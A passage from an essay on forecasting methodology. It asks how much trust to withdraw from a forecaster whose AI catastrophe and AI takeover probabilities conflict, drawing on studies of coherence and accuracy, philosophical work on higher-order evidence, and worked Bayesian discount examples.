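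The improvement mostly disappeared when people's answers on one topic were weighted by their coherence on the other 59. When related statements came in a row, this weighting made almost no difference. When they were far apart, it helped only a little, and not steadily as the groups grew. In the turtle puzzle, Collins and colleagues weighted people's answers to one type of question by their coherence on the other type. This improved accuracy in most cases, though less than weighting answers by their own coherence. Someone who can use Bayes' theorem on one question can probably use it on the next, but knowing who walked on the moon has little to do with knowing about other topics.

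The forecaster who gave the narrower claim a higher probability than the broader one on 14 topics seems to do so habitually, so he is more likely to contradict himself again. But if forecasting AI is more like knowing facts than like solving the turtle puzzle, his contradictions about viruses and blackouts may be weak evidence of how accurate he is on catastrophe. The 10% and the 12% are only one conflict, but it involves the catastrophe estimate itself, and conflicts of this kind went with larger errors in the students' answers.

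A study of 58 students answering trivia questions is limited evidence. Collins and colleagues think that incoherence on closely related topics could predict accuracy better than average incoherence across all topics, but they didn't test this. If they are right, contradictions in someone's other estimates about AI would matter more than contradictions in their estimates about elections.

### How superforecasters reason about probability

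Another approach is to test whether people who have proved accurate are also coherent. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran tournaments in which thousands of people forecast world events. The organisers called the most accurate 2% each year "superforecasters". Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave two surveys to superforecasters, regular forecasters from the same tournaments and students at the University of Pennsylvania. The first had 340 participants, including 173 superforecasters, and the second had 343, including 67.

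The second survey contained five problems that require Bayes' theorem. In one, 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the scan is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Respondents had to estimate how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. The table shows the share of each group who got within one point of the right answer.

| Problem | Right answer | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Students |
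|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer after a positive scan | 7.8% | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| HIV after a positive test | 20% | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Crack in an engine part after a warning | 47% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Which jar a cookie came from | 60% | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Which urn a ball came from | 29% | 34% | 13% | 5% |

Superforecasters did best on every problem, though more than half of them still got three of the five wrong. Those who got a problem wrong were no closer to the right answer than other people who got it wrong, except in one of ten comparisons. So more superforecasters knew or applied the theorem, but they weren't otherwise better at estimating the answers.

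In the first survey, superforecasters were also better at choosing which of two medical tests would give a doctor more information. About 77% of them chose correctly, compared with 63% of regular forecasters and 54% of students. In a spy game that required choosing which records to steal, the gap between the three groups (41%, 36% and 32%, respectively) was small enough to be due to chance.

Mellers and colleagues then combined each person's results on these problems with two other measures: how narrow a range of probabilities they gave for phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful", and how sharply they distinguished "almost impossible" from "almost certain". The combined score correlated 0.46 with being a superforecaster in the first survey and 0.60 in the second. Correcting for measurement error raised these correlations to 0.73 and 0.84. Coherence alone would probably identify superforecasters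 less well, since its correlations with the other two measures were only between 0.08 and 0.25.

These correlations are also likely to be higher than they would be among ordinary forecasters. The surveys compare the top 2% with regular forecasters and leave out most of the people in between, which makes any relationship look stronger. Superforecasters also worked in teams, shared information and reviewed their mistakes together, while the regular forecasters worked alone and had no training in probability. Superforecasters scored higher on intelligence tests too, and intelligence correlates modestly with both accuracy and coherence. Education and practice could improve both accuracy and coherence without either one causing the other.

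The surveys also asked people to reason from numbers supplied in the question. They didn't check whether anyone's own forecasts conflicted, as the 10% and 12% do. A superforecaster who solves the breast cancer problem might still give takeover a higher probability than catastrophe if an interviewer asked about each on a different day.

### The case that inconsistency costs little

The earliest studies found no consistent relationship between coherence and accuracy, and some researchers concluded that there wasn't one. Collins and colleagues think this conclusion was premature. The studies had too few participants to detect a modest correlation, since finding a correlation of 0.2 four times out of five takes about 190 people. They also let opposite errors cancel out when scoring coherence, but not when scoring accuracy. Someone whose estimates for the parts add up to 10 points more than her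 estimate for the whole on one topic, and 10 points less on another, would have an average incoherence of zero, though both sets of estimates are inconsistent.

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, doubt that coherence should be a general standard of rationality. In their example, someone who gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does is coherent. That person is much further from the truth than someone who incoherently gives a 99.9% chance that it does and a 1% chance that it does not. A South African government held a view like the first person's and delayed treatment, which by one estimate led to about 330,000 deaths.

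They also looked for evidence that incoherence harms people. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could in theory pay to swap one for another forever. In 107 articles on the subject, they found no example of anyone being exploited this way. They then searched 1,036 articles on people who choose one lottery but put a higher price on another. Only four of them measured what this cost. In one, a third of participants' choices conflicted with their prices at first, but fewer than 5% did after nine rounds in which traders exploited the conflict. A survey of about 1,000 researchers produced no strong examples either.

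Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm doesn't show it is harmless, since few researchers had looked. Most of the articles are also about what people prefer, while the dispute over catastrophe estimates is about what they believe. The closest evidence on beliefs suggests that inconsistency does do harm. In one experiment, people placed bets that favoured two things both happening over one of them happening, and an earlier experiment with real payoffs gave a similar result. These people made the same error as someone who thinks a takeover is more likely than a catastrophe, and it led them to worse bets. Arkes and colleagues object that neither experiment tested whether people would stop once someone exploited them. But nobody is trading against our forecaster, so she doesn't have that chance to learn.

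The strongest evidence against a link comes from Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), who studied beliefs about the PSA test for prostate cancer. According to Arkes and colleagues, the participants were 125 academics, almost all of them economists. They estimated how common the cancer is, how often the test detects it, how often it correctly clears men without cancer, and how likely a man with a positive result is to have it. Berg and colleagues checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with each other under Bayes' theorem and compared them with the scientific evidence. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

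Consistent estimates can be inaccurate. Suppose a man thinks that 10% of men have a certain cancer, and that a test for it detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm to 20% of healthy men. He correctly calculates that a positive result means a 31% chance of cancer, so his four estimates are consistent. All four could still be far from the truth if he got the first three from a misleading article.

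A result of zero from 125 people doesn't show that there is no relationship, because chance alone could hide a correlation of up to about 0.18 in either direction. But even with a correlation of 0.18, the more consistent of two people picked at random would also be the more accurate only about 56% of the time. Berg and colleagues also found that men's beliefs about the test didn't explain whether they had taken it. They conclude that consistency may be relatively unimportant in decisions that reward accuracy. But if the men's beliefs had little effect on their decisions, those decisions couldn't have shown much harm from inconsistent beliefs.

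The economists and the turtle puzzle give opposite results, probably because only the turtle experiments gave people the information they needed. With that information, good reasoning led to good answers. The economists had to supply the starting numbers themselves, and being consistent could not correct a wrong one.

### Estimates that nobody can score

Estimating the chance of AI catastrophe is more like the economists' task than the turtle puzzle. A forecaster has to choose her own figures for how soon powerful AI will arrive, how well safety methods will work and how governments will react. She can make her figures consistent by working out what 0.5% a year comes to by 2100, but that won't show whether 0.5% was right. The economists' figures could at least be compared with medical research, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe.

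Coherence can't identify people who know the answer either, because nobody knows it. The coherent students included those who knew the facts and were rightly certain. The people estimating C who most resemble those students are the ones who say 0% or 100% to everything, and they are always coherent, however weak their reasons.

Suppose a group consists of the forecaster who gave 10% and 12% and a man who gives 0% to both C and T. After repair, her estimate of C is 11%, so an equal average is 5.5%. Weighting the two by coherence with a β of 100 lowers the average to 2.2%. The weighting more than halves the group's estimate because of her two-point inconsistency, although we have no evidence that the man knows more about AI than she does. The researchers who tested a β of 100 could check whether it made groups more accurate, but for C we have no outcomes to check against.

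The evidence about superforecasters has a similar limit. A typical question in their tournaments was whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. Participants found out the answer within months and could learn from it. Mellers and colleagues note that experts predict better when they get regular, clear feedback and many chances to learn, as weather forecasters do. People who estimate AI catastrophe get no feedback on that estimate. Doing well in a tournament shows skill at short-range questions, which may or may not carry over to questions that run to 2100.

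Researchers could fill part of this gap by asking people for related probabilities about AI over the next year or two, such as the chance that it causes a nationwide blackout and the chance that it causes any large blackout. They could ask the related questions weeks apart, so that people can't easily make their answers match, and then check whether those with inconsistent answers were less accurate. A positive result would show that the link holds for AI as well as for trivia and elections. But it would cover only events that are common enough or soon enough to score, and a person who judges next year's accidents well may have no special insight into whether AI will cause human extinction.

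## Deciding how much trust to withdraw

A reader who has confirmed that the forecaster's 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 conflicts with her 12% for an AI takeover has to decide how much to trust the 10% before the outcome is known. He could trust it as much as before, trust it less in proportion to what the conflict reveals about her, or disregard it.

### When nobody could have met the standard

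People who would withdraw no trust point out that no forecaster can be perfectly coherent, so incoherence alone doesn't set this one apart. Cutting every forecaster's weight by the same fraction leaves the weighted average of their estimates unchanged.

Incoherence can also result from care. Christensen's logician doubts a correct proof because his coffee may have been drugged, and a forecaster might treat a long argument the same way. Suppose she gives 15% to a set of assumptions and has worked out that they lead to catastrophe, but gives catastrophe only 10% because she knows she sometimes makes mistakes in such calculations. A reader has no reason to trust her less for that. But this defence doesn't cover giving 10% to catastrophe and 12% to a permanent takeover, because seeing that a permanent takeover is a catastrophe takes one step, which leaves little room for error.

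The fact that no one can meet the standard also matters less than it seems to. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, traces the objection that such a standard can't apply to us to the principle that people ought to do only what they can do. He accepts this principle for a "thick" sense of "ought", which goes with praise and blame, but rejects it for a "thin" sense, which only measures someone against a standard. People with Capgras delusion, for example, can't help believing that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. We don't blame them, but we still call the belief irrational.

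Smithies thinks that ideal rationality requires logical omniscience, while the ordinary standards we judge each other by allow for human limits. On his view, people approach the ideal by reasoning well, not just by having nearly ideal numbers. He imagines 50 logical theorems and 50 denials of theorems, all so complicated that he could only guess which are which. A credence of 50% in each is reasonable. Someone who guessed them all correctly would have ideal numbers but would have reasoned badly. So a reader should care mainly about how the forecaster arrived at her 10%, and a conflict is a clue to that.

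Ordinary standards still don't excuse every inconsistency. Like Dogramaci, Elga and Rayo (2021) think in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that people can be excused for missing the answer to a hard logic problem, but not for missing an obvious consequence of what they believe. The conflict between the 10% and the 12% is obvious.

The forecaster may have a full excuse under Hacking's standard, for instance because she had never considered the two claims together. Her inconsistency could still be a reason to trust her estimate less. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, describes a hospital doctor who diagnoses a patient, prescribes drugs, and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. Even if the hospital gave him no choice, he should be less confident in his diagnosis until he has rechecked it, because tired doctors make more mistakes.

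An excusable conflict is uninformative about a forecaster's reliability only if reliable forecasters produce such conflicts as often as unreliable ones do. For example, no one can name a remote digit of π without computing it, so a credence of 10% in a particular digit doesn't separate good reasoners from bad ones. Reliable forecasters may also produce small gaps between quick answers almost as often as unreliable ones, since even careful people's guesses vary by several points. But they are probably less likely to give takeover 60% and catastrophe 10% in the same paragraph.

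### Evidence about one's own thinking

Philosophers call facts like the doctor's 36 hours without sleep higher-order evidence. His lack of sleep isn't evidence about the patient, and it matters to the diagnosis only because it may have impaired his judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* also mentions drugs, bias, and disagreement with someone equally well informed. A conflict between a forecaster's own estimates is similar. It isn't evidence about AI, but it shows that at least one of the estimates is flawed.

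The forecaster can't defend one of her estimates by assuming that it is correct. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. The first would beg the question if he reasoned that the answer is $43, so his friend must have made a mistake. Likewise, the forecaster can't argue that the mistake must be in the 12% because the 10% is correct. She can argue that the mistake is more likely to be in the 12% because she spent a year on the 10% and ten seconds on the 12%. That argument doesn't assume that either number is right.

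The same rule applies to a reader who thinks 10% is absurdly high. He can't treat the high estimate as proof that the forecaster is unreliable and then dismiss it because she is unreliable. Philosophers disagree about how strict the rule should be. Some would let people rely partly on their own reasoning about the disputed question, but Christensen points out that people can do this and still discount that reasoning somewhat.

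Evidence of this kind matters most to people who rely on the reasoning it casts doubt on. Christensen, in *Rationality for the Self-Aware* (2021), imagines a pilot, Amelia, who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach the town of Sitka, then notices she is at 11,000 feet, where lack of oxygen often impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. Christensen thinks she should doubt the calculation, but that someone else with the same formula and instrument readings can be confident in it, even knowing that Amelia may be short of oxygen. A reader who has worked through the forecaster's model of catastrophe and agrees with every step is in that person's position, and can largely ignore her slip about takeover. The slip matters much more to a reader who only saw "10%" in a newspaper, because he relies entirely on her judgment.

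The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes an approach in which people treat themselves like measuring instruments and match their confidence to how reliable they expect to be. A reader can treat a forecaster the same way.

### Working out a discount

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that the forecaster is reliable. If she is, he would adopt her estimate of 10%; otherwise, he would learn nothing from it and fall back on the 3% he would have believed without her. His own estimate is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 3% = 7.2%.

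Now he learns about the conflict. Suppose it is a small one, of a kind he would expect to find in 50% of reliable forecasters and 70% of unreliable ones. Out of 100 forecasters like her, 60 are reliable, and 30 of those have such a conflict. Of the 40 unreliable ones, 28 have one. She is one of these 58, so the chance that she is reliable falls from 60% to 30 in 58, or about 52%, and his estimate falls to 6.6%.

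Suppose instead that the conflict is glaring, and he would expect one like it in 5% of reliable forecasters and 40% of unreliable ones. There are then 3 reliable forecasters with the conflict and 16 unreliable ones, so the chance that she is reliable falls to 16% and his estimate falls to 4.1%. The table also includes a reader whose fallback is 20%.

| What the reader learns | Chance that she is reliable | His estimate, fallback 3% | His estimate, fallback 20% |
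|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| A conflict found in 50% of reliable and 50% of unreliable forecasters | 60% | 7.2% | 14.0% |
| A conflict found in 50% and 70% | 52% | 6.6% | 14.8% |
| A conflict found in 5% and 40% | 16% | 4.1% | 18.4% |

In the second row, withdrawing no trust is right. In the last column, the reader's estimate rises as his trust falls, because he was already more worried than the forecaster. So a critic who shows that the forecaster is unreliable has not shown that the risk is below 10%. The critic would also need a reason to think the fallback is low.

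The result depends only on how many times more common such conflicts are among unreliable forecasters than among reliable ones. A conflict found in 10% of reliable and 80% of unreliable forecasters would also leave the reader at 4.1%. Nobody has measured that ratio for forecasts about AI. The studies of students answering trivia questions suggest that conflicts in related answers go with larger errors, but those questions had answers that some of the students knew.

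Consistency should also raise trust. If the reader checks a forecaster for the small conflict and finds none, she belongs to the group that passes, which contains 30 reliable and 12 unreliable forecasters. The chance that she is reliable therefore rises to 71%, and the reader's estimate rises to 8.0%. A reader who lowers his trust after every conflict but never raises it after a clean check will trust forecasters too little.

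### Who gets checked

The calculation assumes that the reader knows how hard someone looked for the conflict, which critics seldom report. Someone who has published ten estimates on related claims has given critics 45 pairs to compare, while someone who has published only one can't have contradicted herself.

Suppose any two estimates have a 2% chance of conflicting if the forecaster is reliable and a 5% chance if she isn't. A critic who checks all 45 pairs among ten estimates will find at least one conflict for about 60% of reliable forecasters and 90% of unreliable ones. So if people hear only that a critic found a conflict, most reliable forecasters who publish this much will look careless to them.

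A single conflict can be a reason for less trust or for more, depending on how many clean pairs the critic compared. If the critic compares only one pair and it conflicts, the chance that the forecaster is reliable falls from 60% to 37.5%, and the reader with the 3% fallback ends up with an estimate of 5.6%. If exactly one of 45 pairs conflicts, the chance rises from 60% to 70%, and the reader ends up with an estimate of 7.9%. It rises because an unreliable forecaster would have had more than two conflicts on average, so a record with only one is better than the reader expected. These figures treat the pairs as independent, which they aren't, because one badly chosen number can conflict with several others.

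Critics also check forecasters they disagree with more closely than those they agree with. If a critic compares 45 pairs of estimates from a forecaster he disagrees with and five from an equally reliable one he agrees with, he has a 60% chance of finding an inconsistency in the first and a 10% chance in the second. This gap can arise even if he honestly reports everything he finds.

Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, worries about a similar imbalance in the arguments themselves. A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, he thinks a small, intelligent community has spent a lot of time developing the case that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into the case against. Someone who finds the idea silly is more likely to do something else than to spend years refuting it. The arguments for danger may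 therefore look stronger than they are. But people who doubt the danger have more reason to look for mistakes in high estimates, so the search for contradictions may be biased the other way.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk and openly leave out reasons why they might underestimate it. They justify this by saying that people who want governments to restrict freedoms because of a high estimate have to defend that estimate. That may be a fair rule for deciding who must justify a policy, but someone who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is needs both sets of reasons, and needs to know how well the low estimates would survive the same checks as the high ones.

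A reader can partly correct for a critic's selective scrutiny by asking how many pairs of estimates the critic compared and whether he spent as long on any forecaster with the opposite view. If nobody knows, the reader can spend an hour looking for inconsistencies in the numbers of a forecaster whose estimate he likes.

### Pointing out the conflict and watching the repair

The conflict between the 10% and the 12% doesn't show which number is wrong. Often the quickest way to learn more is to point out the conflict to the forecaster and see what she does.

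Elga and Rayo explain why this might help. In their example, two people are trying to complete an English word that ends in MT. Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but one fills in the blanks at once while the other leaves them empty. The second person would recognise "dreamt" if someone asked whether it was a word ending in MT. Elga and Rayo conclude that a description of what people know has to include what they can use it for. They represent a person by a table with a separate, coherent set of credences for each kind of situation. As a person's attention shifts, different information becomes available to her.

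The forecaster's two answers may draw on different considerations, and when an interviewer shows her both answers, she can weigh all of those considerations together.

The interviewer should first ask her to write down her reasons for each number, without mentioning the conflict. He then points it out, gives her some time and asks for a revised pair. Here are some possible results:

- She cuts takeover to 8% and keeps 10% for catastrophe, and her written reasons show a detailed model behind the 10% and very little behind the 12%. The conflict then says almost nothing about her catastrophe estimate.
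- She raises catastrophe to 18% because the question about takeover reminded her of a danger she had left out. The reader should now use the 18%, and may wonder what else is missing.
- She changes both numbers to 11% without giving a reason. Her numbers are coherent again, but she has only corrected the arithmetic, and the reader has learned that she doesn't hold either number very firmly.
- She understands the problem and keeps both numbers. This is the worst sign of the four, because lack of attention no longer explains the conflict.

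We can add the result to the earlier calculation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of reliable forecasters who had the small conflict would give a well-reasoned repair, compared with 30% of unreliable ones. The conflict had reduced the chance that she was reliable to 52%. A well-reasoned repair raises that chance to 71%, and the estimate of the reader with the 3% fallback rises from 6.6% to 8.0%, above the 7.2% he started with. A poor repair lowers the chance to 31% and his estimate to 5.2%.

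The test can fail if people often quote her 10%, because she then has a motive to protect it and change the other number. Articulate people can also invent good reasons on the spot. Sempere lists this among the weaknesses of his own essay, since putting a feeling into words can turn into rationalising it. Asking for her reasons beforehand makes it harder to invent new ones, but she may have invented them years ago. The test also only works on someone who will answer, so it can't explain a conflict between the median answers of two groups of survey respondents.

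### Setting the number aside

Some critics think that catastrophe estimates deserve little weight however consistent they are. Sempere distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts. He compares them to the argument for funding government entirely through a tax on land value, which says that the tax can't lead anyone to make inefficient decisions because the supply of land is fixed. The reasoning seems sound, but someone has to measure what the land is worth, and that might reintroduce the inefficiency.

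Many of the arguments about AI that Sempere first absorbed assumed systems quite different from today's. He isn't sure which old concerns, such as a drive for world domination, apply to deep learning systems, or how much. He finds the problem severe for predictions ten or thirty years ahead, and thinks a 70% or 80% probability of catastrophe within our lifetimes is probably wrong.

Sempere doesn't discard the estimates, though. His own is around 10%. He suggests that forecasters ask what probability a model gives, whether the model is roughly correct, and how likely a catastrophe is if it isn't. This is the discount calculation with "the model is correct" in place of "the forecaster is reliable". For example, if an argument gives 80%, there is a one in four chance that its concepts are sound, and the risk is 5% if they aren't, the result is about 24%. This discount can apply even when nobody's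 numbers conflict, because a consistent argument can still rest on poor concepts.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and say governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities at all. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. She could extrapolate from similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. She could derive the number from a well-tested theory, as scientists partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for technological progress and governance. Or she could ask people to trust her judgment because of her record.

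A forecaster's track record can't help, they argue, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never says less than 1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the first has the better record would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They also cite a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. A quarter of the AI experts still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

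Narayanan and Kapoor's objections don't rely on incoherence. The closest they come is remarking that the tournament might have produced different numbers if the organisers had worded the questions differently. Their objections apply equally to a forecaster who says 10% and 12% and to one who says 11% both times, so a critic can't cite them as a reason to ignore only the first. Someone who accepts their argument would have ignored the first forecaster's 10% even before learning that she also said 12%.

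Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments must be able to explain a decision to the people it burdens. They don't object to forecasts of AI catastrophe in academic work, and accept that companies and other private decision makers may find them helpful. They recommend policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. He thought that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high.

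Their doubts apply to the discount calculation as well. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that people should allow for the chance that their own assessment of a risk is mistaken. They agree, but add that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so anyone who follows this advice has to guess. The reader's 60% is such a guess, and so is his 3%, which happens to equal the median answer of the AI experts in the tournament. If he had used the median superforecaster's 0.38% as his fallback, he would have started at 6.2% instead of 7.2%.

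But anyone who sets the forecaster's number aside must still make a decision. The foundation described earlier values safety programmes at $1 million for each percentage point of risk, so it would fund a $5 million programme at 7.2% or 6.6% and decline at 4.1%. If it ignored the forecaster and used the 3%, it would also decline, which amounts to betting that the risk is below 5%.
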